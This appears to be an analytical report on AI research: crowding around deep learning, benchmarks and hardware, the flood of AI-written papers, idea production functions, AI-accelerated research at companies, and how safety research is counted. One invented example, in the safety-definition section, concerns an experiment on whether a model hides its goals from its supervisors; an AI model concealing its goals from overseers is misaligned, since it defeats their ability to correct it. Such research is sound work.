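An invented example shows when variety helps. Researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. Approach A has an 80 percent chance of being workable, and approach B has a 20 percent chance, whether or not A is workable. Each group has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem if its approach is workable and no chance if it isn't.

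If *a* groups try A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9^a). If *b* groups try B, it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^b). The chance that somebody solves the problem is 1 minus the chance that both approaches fail. For 15 groups on A and five on B, that is 1 − (1 − 0.635) × (1 − 0.082), or 67 percent.

| Groups in the field | Everyone on A | Three quarters on A, one quarter on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
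| 20 | 70% | 67% |
| 40 | 79% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 84% |

Variety helps only once the field is crowded. When 27 groups are already working on approach A, the next group adds more by trying approach B. With 100 groups on A, one of them will almost certainly succeed if A can work at all, so the only way to improve the odds further is to try something else in case it can't.

Individual groups have little reason to switch, though. A group's chance of success is 8 percent on A and 2 percent on B, however many others have chosen A. A student who needs results to graduate will sensibly choose A, even when the field would gain more from another attempt at B. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) cites a more general model of this conflict by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even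 though it would be better if some of them kept developing an alternative.

The example leaves out some advantages of crowding. Groups that use the same approach can share software and learn from each other's mistakes, so a larger crowd may raise everyone's chances. The example also assumes that both approaches lead to equally good results. If B would lead to something much better, the field should spread out sooner.

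### Whether AI research has become less varied

Klinger and colleagues measured variety in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI, using arXiv's categories and the vocabulary typical of AI papers. A program then found topics by looking for words that often appear in the same abstracts. After discarding topics that were too general or hard to interpret, they had about 560 left.

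They measured variety in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly the topics share the papers. One version adds up the squares of the shares, so two equal topics score 0.5, while a 90/10 split scores 0.82 and counts as less varied.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, judging by how rarely they appear in the same paper. It ignores how many papers each topic has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines these ideas. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, and adds up the results.

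Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose sharply after 2012 but stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues found broadly similar results when they used another definition of AI, another program for identifying topics, or the same number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline. Variety stopped growing while the field was growing very fast, with sixty percent of the AI papers in the collection appearing after 2018.

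Even if the variety of AI research stays constant, the amount of work on unusual ideas can grow with the field. If a rare topic keeps 0.1 percent of the papers while the field grows from 10,000 papers to 100,000, the number of papers on that topic rises from ten to 100. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may miss this growth. They also acknowledge that some variety may be of little use, for instance if academics stick to older methods because they lack the skills or computers for the best ones.

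These measures also capture topics better than methods. A paper on tumours and a paper on translation probably count as different topics even if both use the same kind of neural network. This may be why variety rose after 2012, when researchers were applying deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to one problem after another.

Koch and Peterson (2024) provide more direct evidence on methods in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Older methods therefore lost much of their share of a growing field, though not necessarily many papers.

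University research was more varied than company research. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 random papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, and the company papers scored lower on every measure of variety. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and GPUs, while academics did more work on medical images, epidemics, and law and ethics.

Differences between individual organisations were less clear. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with many AI papers, adjusting for how much each published between 2018 and 2020. Companies' research was usually less varied than that of the other organisations, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only five of the 18 versions of the analysis. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the organisations with the least varied research, along with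 Google and Microsoft, though these estimates are very uncertain. All four universities collaborate heavily with companies. An extra AI professor at one of them may therefore add less variety than one at a smaller university.

All these data predate ChatGPT, so they show how the crowding began but not how far it has gone since.

### How benchmarks and chips favour popular methods

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government about the history of AI research. They explain the rise of deep learning largely through benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their programs. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would run their programs on recordings the programs had never processed, and the team with the most accurate program would win a grant, but every team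 had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on rules, and the next year it won easily.

Benchmarks later spread to most of AI, and a record score became almost essential for publishing at the leading conferences. The safest project is therefore a slight improvement to the current best method. An approach that needs ten years of work will probably score badly at first, so a student who chooses it may have nothing to publish.

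Benchmarks also tend to reward accuracy above everything else. AI papers used to include graphs of how accuracy rose with the amount of data, but tables of final scores have largely replaced them. A method that learns well from little data can look worse than a larger network trained on far more. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, repeats this criticism and notes that benchmarks suit deep learning because developers can reliably raise its scores by making models bigger.

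Computer chips can favour a method too. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses that term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge numbers of multiplications these networks need. Training them became practical only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for video games and film effects. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

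Deep learning's success may now put other ideas at a similar disadvantage. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which improves a whole passage in steps instead of adding one word at a time. University researchers added to the transformer's advantage with FlashAttention, which made transformers faster and therefore harder for competing designs to beat.

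Nobody can count the good ideas researchers dropped for these reasons. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not have been good enough.

### New ideas in very large fields

Crowding could also make new ideas harder to notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how citations change as the number of papers a field publishes each year increases, using 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 fields from 1960 to 2014.

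In larger fields, the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations. The top 1 percent of papers in electrical engineering received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The rank correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's, which would be 1 if the order never changed, was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

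Chu and Evans also measured whether papers disrupted earlier work. They counted a paper as disruptive if most later papers that cited it did not also cite its sources, which suggests that it had replaced those sources rather than built on them. About 49 percent of papers were disruptive when a field published 1,000 a year, compared with 27 percent at 10,000 and 13 percent at 100,000.

They suggest two explanations. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors stay close to familiar ideas. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention and none has time to spread through the whole field. Both problems could be severe in AI, which had 258,000 publications in 2024 by Stanford HAI's broad count.

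But field size may not cause the stagnation. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans raise the possibility that a field settles on a productive set of ideas and grows because of them, in which case researchers would have good reason to keep citing the same papers. Field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out.

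AI itself is also a counterexample. It was one of the ten largest fields in their data, yet deep learning displaced most of its established methods within a few years of 2012. Evidently, a large field can still change direction quickly when a new method is clearly better.

### The flood of papers written with AI

Reviewers now face far more papers than two years ago, but AI tools are probably a bigger cause than growth in the number of AI researchers. Theoretical computer science is a good test because it has had no hiring boom. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, but its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Its organisers blame AI tools, which have made it much easier for people to solve important open problems without understanding them.

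The organisers expected an increase and introduced new rules as an experiment. STOC's call for papers limits each author to five submissions. Authors must be human, give their names, post each paper publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk explaining the work. STOC's instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

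The organisers worry that authors who don't understand their own papers can't explain why a problem matters or what researchers should study next. If such authors are common, AI-written papers could narrow research even when they are correct, because they would answer old questions without raising new ones.

arXiv has the same problem on a larger scale. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. If the growth rate from 2016 to 2024 had continued, the 2026 figure would have been about 24,700. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools and reports that the number of submissions per author is rising sharply. A larger number of researchers wouldn't by itself make each of them submit more.

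On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month while it works out a better policy. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns submitting. Submissions kept growing at first, and arXiv received about 42,000 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

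The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to the other categories roughly doubled. If AI tools and ordinary growth explain the doubling elsewhere, something specific to AI must explain the remaining threefold increase.

Additional university researchers can explain only a small part of that. New AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and fewer people started computer science doctorates in 2025. AI researchers may have been quicker to use the new tools, and people from other fields may have started writing about AI. The number of AI researchers may also have grown faster in other countries, particularly China.

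Conference figures also support this. Submissions to ICLR, the AI conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to STOC's organisers, while submissions to STOC, a theory conference, roughly doubled and those to two other theory conferences rose by 50 and 66 percent. Because theory submissions also grew, AI tools could explain much of ICLR's growth, though probably not all of it.

A department that hired fewer AI professors would therefore do little to relieve reviewers. But if Chu and Evans are right about overloaded readers, AI-written papers make it harder for any new idea to get noticed, even one from researchers who wrote their paper without AI.

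### The case for concentrating on one approach

Having a variety of approaches did not help AI much in its early decades. Koch and Peterson write that from the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers pursued many different theories of intelligence with generous grants and little supervision. They split into rival camps and had no agreed way to compare their ideas. They promised far more than they could deliver, and funding collapsed in the late 1980s.

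Benchmarks ended many of those disputes and sometimes helped an unpopular method win. The statistical program beat the rules that most speech researchers preferred, and AlexNet beat established image recognition methods when few people believed in neural networks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks but calls their success in driving progress undeniable. But it may be harder for an unpopular method to win today, because it would have to compete with models that cost millions of dollars to train.

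Most importantly, deep learning has continued to improve. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the returns from larger models had been diminishing for years, and he expected researchers to look for new directions once scaling stalled. Yet by 2026, AI tools could help people solve open problems in theoretical computer science that experts considered important.

Each such success is a reason to raise the estimate of A's chances in the two-approach example. If A were 95 percent likely to be workable instead of 80 percent, 40 groups would solve the problem 94 percent of the time if they all worked on A and 92 percent of the time if they split 30/10. Crowding that looked wasteful in 2018 may therefore have been sensible. In the example, splitting would again be better if people wanted something that deep learning does badly, such as systems whose decisions they can fully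 explain.

Concentration within AI may also expand what scientists in other fields can do. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists could previously determine only through slow laboratory work. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015 the use of deep learning and other AI methods has grown faster than total research output in all four broad scientific areas it covered. The use of linear and logistic regression, which are older and easier to interpret, stagnated or grew more slowly than total output.

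However, scientists who all use AI may start to choose similar problems. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study, cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, who found that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole. One plausible reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established questions.

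### What other fields of computer science lose and gain

Fields outside AI have lost many academic positions, mostly because universities are hiring less. Between the 2024 and 2026 hiring rounds, the estimated number of advertised positions in these fields fell by about 277. If AI's share of all positions had stayed at 21 percent instead of rising to 29 percent, other fields would have had about 47 more positions in 2026, so the shift towards AI explains only about a sixth of the fall.

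The loss was also uneven. Security's share of advertised positions rose, so the share left for the remaining fields, such as theory, programming languages and computer graphics, fell by about 45 percent. These estimates are rough, and they can't show how many AI posts went to people who work partly in another field.

AI may have crowded out other specialties more among doctoral students than among professors. Between 2012 and 2021, the number of doctorates awarded each year rose in AI and fell by roughly the same amount across other specialties. This would happen if departments had a fixed number of places and students increasingly chose AI. But students may also have lost interest in other specialties for different reasons.

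Small fields are more vulnerable than these totals suggest. Klinger and colleagues point out that a research topic may need a minimum level of activity to survive. If a department's only two professors of programming languages retire and it replaces them with AI professors, it can no longer train doctoral students in that subject and would have trouble restarting later.

Other fields gain new problems and tools in return. At STOC 2026, theorists held workshops on understanding language models and on whether AI can do theory. Systems researchers have found plenty of work in making models cheaper to train and run. Some of this work wouldn't otherwise exist, but a theorist who spends a year on language models can't spend that year on the field's older questions.

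AI itself could eventually suffer if these fields shrink. It depends on GPUs, which were first developed for computer graphics, and PagedAttention adapted the way operating systems manage memory. Companies employ many systems engineers who could borrow ideas in the same way, so the damage might be modest for problems these companies already recognize, but it would probably be greater for ideas with no obvious commercial use yet.

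## Whether more university effort brings breakthroughs sooner

The disagreement about pace comes down to how much sooner AI would reach a given level if universities had 20 percent more AI researchers, which is testable in principle. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an advance now two and a half years away would arrive between a few days and five weeks earlier. A rare idea that opens a new line of work could matter much more, but nobody can forecast such ideas.

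### The idea production function

Economists relate researchers to discoveries with an idea production function. A common version is:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

For AI, the symbols mean:

- A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises tenfold when an equally good model needs a tenth of the compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- L is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant for how productive research is overall.
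- λ is how much additional researchers add. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they are only 41 percent faster, because they partly duplicate each other's work.
- φ is the effect of past ideas on new ones. Past ideas help if φ is above 0 and hinder if it is below 0, for instance because the easy discoveries are gone.

When φ = 1, a fixed number of researchers raises A by the same percentage every year. When φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks unless the number of researchers keeps growing. When φ is above 1, the percentage rises even with a fixed number of researchers.

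Computer chips are the classic example of φ below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Past ideas may still have helped chip designers, but not enough to keep density growing at the same rate without many more researchers.

### Estimates of λ and φ

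*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates for research in general, many based on patents. The estimates of λ range from 0.12 to 0.85, so duplication seems to be common. Those of φ range from 0.02 to 1.44, too widely to tell whether progress would slow or accelerate with a fixed number of researchers.

λ and φ are hard to estimate separately, so researchers often estimate λ/(1 − φ), called the return to research. If the return is 0.5 and research effort grows 10 percent a year, A grows 5 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4 for the economy as a whole, which gives a return of 0.31.

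Returns to research effort seem to be higher in software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) studied computer chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Chess had the best data and a return of about 0.83. The median estimates were above 1, but the survey stresses that the data are limited and its conclusions tentative. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, uses a default of 1.25 for software.

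If AI systems could fully replace human researchers and computing power didn't hold them back, a return above 1 would mean that each improvement adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The basic equation leaves out computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced L with a combination of researchers and research compute to find out how easily one can substitute for the other. For example, a researcher with few chips might compensate by designing better small experiments.

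The study used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a company responds to cheaper chips by using far more of them per employee, that suggests chips can do some of the work of people. In the basic version of the model, a 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to salaries was associated with a 2.6 percent rise in compute per employee, which makes the two good substitutes.

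The second version counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each experiment cost more. On this measure, the estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu can't tell from the data which version is right. They had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments took the rest. The definitions differ somewhat, but the gap is large enough to show that outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their compute.

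A university department can contribute by hiring good AI researchers if people and compute are substitutes, but if they are not, it should probably buy chips first.

### An illustrative calculation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and uses it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6).

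Suppose the number of university AI researchers rises by 20 percent at once, with λ = 0.5. Their discoveries come faster by a factor of 1.2^0.5, or 1.095. If universities supply 10 percent of the useful gains, overall progress speeds up by 0.95 percent, and the hundredfold gain arrives about 9 days early. If they supply 40 percent, progress speeds up by 3.8 percent and the gain arrives about 34 days early.

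Both shares are assumptions, since nobody has measured the actual share. The lower one fits the evidence better, because universities originated 19 percent of the methods on Barnett's list, and the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply that universities contributed at most about 12 percent of the gain in initial training.

The calculation also assumes φ = 1. With a return of 1.25 and λ = 0.5, φ would be 0.6, and some of the extra discoveries would only use up ideas others were about to find. The table compares the two cases, assuming research effort elsewhere grows fast enough to keep efficiency rising sixfold a year.

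| Universities' share of useful gains | Days gained if φ = 1 | Days gained if φ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 40% | 34 | 16 |

Even if universities supplied every useful gain, the breakthrough would come only 82 days sooner in the more favourable case. A 20 percent increase in researchers is large for a university system but small compared with how quickly the field is moving.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small language models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. They also note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year by tracking the least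 compute needed to match the capabilities of earlier models.

Some of this spread comes from measuring different things, and some from methods that save more compute in larger models. If progress is threefold a year, the 9 and 34 days become 14 and 56, and if it is tenfold, they become 7 and 27. The universities' contribution looks smaller in days when progress is faster because everything else arrives sooner too.

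### What the calculation leaves out

Compute also grows, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips increases 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew that fast and efficiency grew sixfold a year, their combined effect would grow about 20-fold a year and reach a hundredfold gain in a year and a half. Additional university researchers would then bring that date forward by only about 3 days with a 10 percent share, or 13 days with a 40 percent share.

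Training researchers takes time as well. A hundredfold gain that began in December 2026 would be complete in mid-2029, when doctoral students who started in 2026 would be about halfway through. Students contribute before they graduate, but an immediate 20 percent increase would have to come mostly from professors and students who already work on something else. The calculation doesn't include the loss to their old fields.

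The most serious omission from smooth equations is rare ideas. These equations represent discoveries as a steady flow, but much of the measured progress in AI came from a few large jumps, such as the transformer and, more recently, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

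Suppose a new idea would improve efficiency tenfold and nobody else would find it in time. At the ordinary rate of sixfold a year, that improvement would equal 1.3 years of progress. If the additional university researchers raised the chance of such an idea by two percentage points, the expected gain would be another 9 days, as much as from all their routine work in the 10 percent case. But this average is misleading, because the most likely result is no gain and the alternative is a gain of more than a year. How much the new researchers raise that chance probably depends on whether they try unusual approaches or follow popular ones.

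### How much recent progress comes from better methods

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see data that outsiders can't. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

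The academic supercomputer Horizon could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months. Using it that way would be impractical, but the gap in computing power between universities and companies is much narrower than a comparison of data centers suggests. This weakens one argument for the view that companies set the pace of AI progress.

However, Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments take most of a company's research compute, a university that could afford the final training run still couldn't afford the experiments needed to learn how to do it well. Kaplan's account is also equally compatible with company researchers having found nearly all of the better methods.

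OpenAI's pretraining loss suddenly began to fall faster in 2026. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

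gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. This is a more ordinary explanation than AI systems doing research, and the earlier figures fit it fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

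Loss also does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, loss seems to change sometimes without a matching change in capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two general measures of capability do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss.

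Under either explanation, university research is unlikely to have caused the sudden change. Published papers accumulate gradually and are available to every developer, so they can't easily explain why one company's trend changed in a particular month. They could still have supplied some of the methods OpenAI used.

### AI systems that do AI research

Companies now also have AI models as a source of research effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. In a standard test, Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

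METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI assistance affected Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings: Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when the comparison included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

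Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both methods and compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. New methods depend on both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
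3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the requirement to about ten times.

Cotra stresses that working ten times faster is different from having ten times as many people, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring, however many people it added. People who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, which is the problem λ describes, while one person who works faster can learn from each result before trying the next idea. If Cotra is right, university departments can't match this gain in company research by adding people.

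There are two good objections to METR's explanation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy them more chips for experiments. If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-time gain about a year later.

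Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on a capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. In September 2026, before METR published its findings on Anthropic, they roughly estimated the actual effect at 9 percent and rising.

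### What this means for university researchers

AI research assistants could make universities less important to the pace of progress. Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can. If companies' contributions doubled in speed in the illustrative calculation while universities' stayed the same, a university share of 10 percent would drop to about 5 percent, and the additional researchers would bring the hundredfold gain forward by two or three days instead of 9. A share of 40 percent would drop to 25 percent, and the gain would come about 14 days sooner instead of 34.

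But universities can buy access to public models, and small groups could benefit most, because a group of three has no engineers to write its software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

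Some university groups could afford that. A professor with a modest grant might now be able to test ideas that used to require several students. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a university group would still have needed a company to learn whether its method mattered in practice.

People also chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. If AI systems can do everything except choose problems well, people who choose problems become the scarce resource. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit of this kind. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the people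 could do alone. The limit is proportional to L, so 20 percent more people would raise it by 20 percent.

Universities have thousands of people who choose their own problems, so a limit like this would favour them. But it holds research back only when computing power is abundant, and most university groups have far less than that. AI research assistants will therefore probably speed up frontier progress more at companies than at universities. The balance could be different for ideas that a group can test with little computing power.

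### What data would settle the disagreement

The four views part on facts that someone could measure, though companies hold most of the necessary data.

| Fact in dispute | Why it matters | Data that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of useful gains that comes from universities | The view that university ideas set the pace needs a large share | The origin of each method in a new frontier model, and how much more compute the model would need without it |
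| How soon companies would have found the same methods | A short delay favours the view that companies set the pace | Dates of companies' internal discoveries, compared with publication dates |
| Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute | If they can't, hiring without buying chips achieves little | Later results of similar research groups that did and didn't get time on shared computers |
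| What a new PhD adds to a company that uses AI agents | The view that universities matter through people needs this to stay high | Companies' hiring, and the share of advances that came from people at each level of experience |
| Whether unpopular approaches yield more per additional researcher | The view that crowding narrows research predicts that they do | Long-term results of grants for popular and unpopular approaches, including the failures |

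Companies have begun to release some relevant figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its compute. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly efficiency improves inside companies, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and how many technical advances come from AI. Those figures would greatly improve estimates of λ and φ. None of them would measure how many of the methods began in a university, the number that most affects the illustrative calculation.

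Researchers could study the question about scarce compute without the companies' help. The National AI Research Resource already allocates computing time to university groups. If it chose at random among equally good applications, researchers could compare the groups that got time with those that didn't a few years later and see how much the extra computing had mattered.

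## Which safety questions universities study and which companies study

Universities publish more AI safety research than companies do, including most of the work on bias and misinformation. But the two groups seem to study much the same topics when they research the behaviour of highly capable models. Neither publishes much about what happens once the public is using a model. These comparisons depend on what counts as safety research, and estimates of its share of AI research range from about 2 to 8 percent.

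### How the definition changes the count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at a Washington think tank, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety. Its *How we define AI safety* counts a paper as safety research if its main subject is making AI systems work properly in real use without causing much harm. The definition covers research on bias, explainability and noisy data, but not general improvements in accuracy, even though more accurate systems are often safer.

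Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also define safety research broadly, but cover only generative AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower definition. It counts only papers on frontier models and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and puts fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability in other categories. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, count only technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents.

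Four invented studies show how much these definitions differ:

- A test of whether a hiring chatbot discriminates by race counts for ETO and for Strauss and colleagues, but not under the two narrower definitions.
- A way to train a chatbot on medical records without exposing patients' data counts for Strauss and colleagues, but probably not under the other three definitions.
- A proposed law requiring audits of frontier developers counts for Strauss and colleagues and in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. It probably doesn't count for ETO, and Delaney and colleagues exclude it because it isn't technical.
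- An experiment on whether a model hides its goals from its supervisors counts under all four.

The proposed law shows that a narrow definition can include papers that a broad one leaves out.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 under its broad definition, or roughly 2 percent of AI research. Stanford HAI searched papers at six AI conferences for keywords on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, and found 1,521 matching papers in 2025, up from 329 in 2019. At the four general conferences among the six, these made up about 8 percent of accepted papers, roughly the same share as in 2019. That share is probably higher than ETO's because ETO's total includes a great many routine applications of AI.

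For the narrow count, an AI model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three of those general conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

The broad share stayed flat while the narrow share rose more than 25-fold at largely the same conferences. By 2025 the narrow count was more than three quarters as large as the broad one. Both counts could be right if work on language models had displaced most of the older research on fairness, privacy and reliability. More likely, the keyword search misses some papers that the AI model finds.

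On either count, safety research has at least kept up with the growth of AI research. The three conferences accepted 3,344 more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and safety papers in the narrow sense made up 374 of that increase, or 11 percent. If ten new AI professors each published six papers a year, together they would publish about five safety papers a year at a share of 8 percent, or about one at ETO's 2 percent.

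### Who publishes safety research

Universities publish more AI safety papers than companies do. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon ranks first with 646 articles and Tsinghua second with 588. Google (363) and Microsoft (326) are the only companies among the ten most prolific organisations. Google's articles average about 200 citations, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's.

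Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten most prolific companies with 93 articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. This is partly because the definition is broad and would include making a car's cameras reliable in bad weather, and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic publish relatively few papers.

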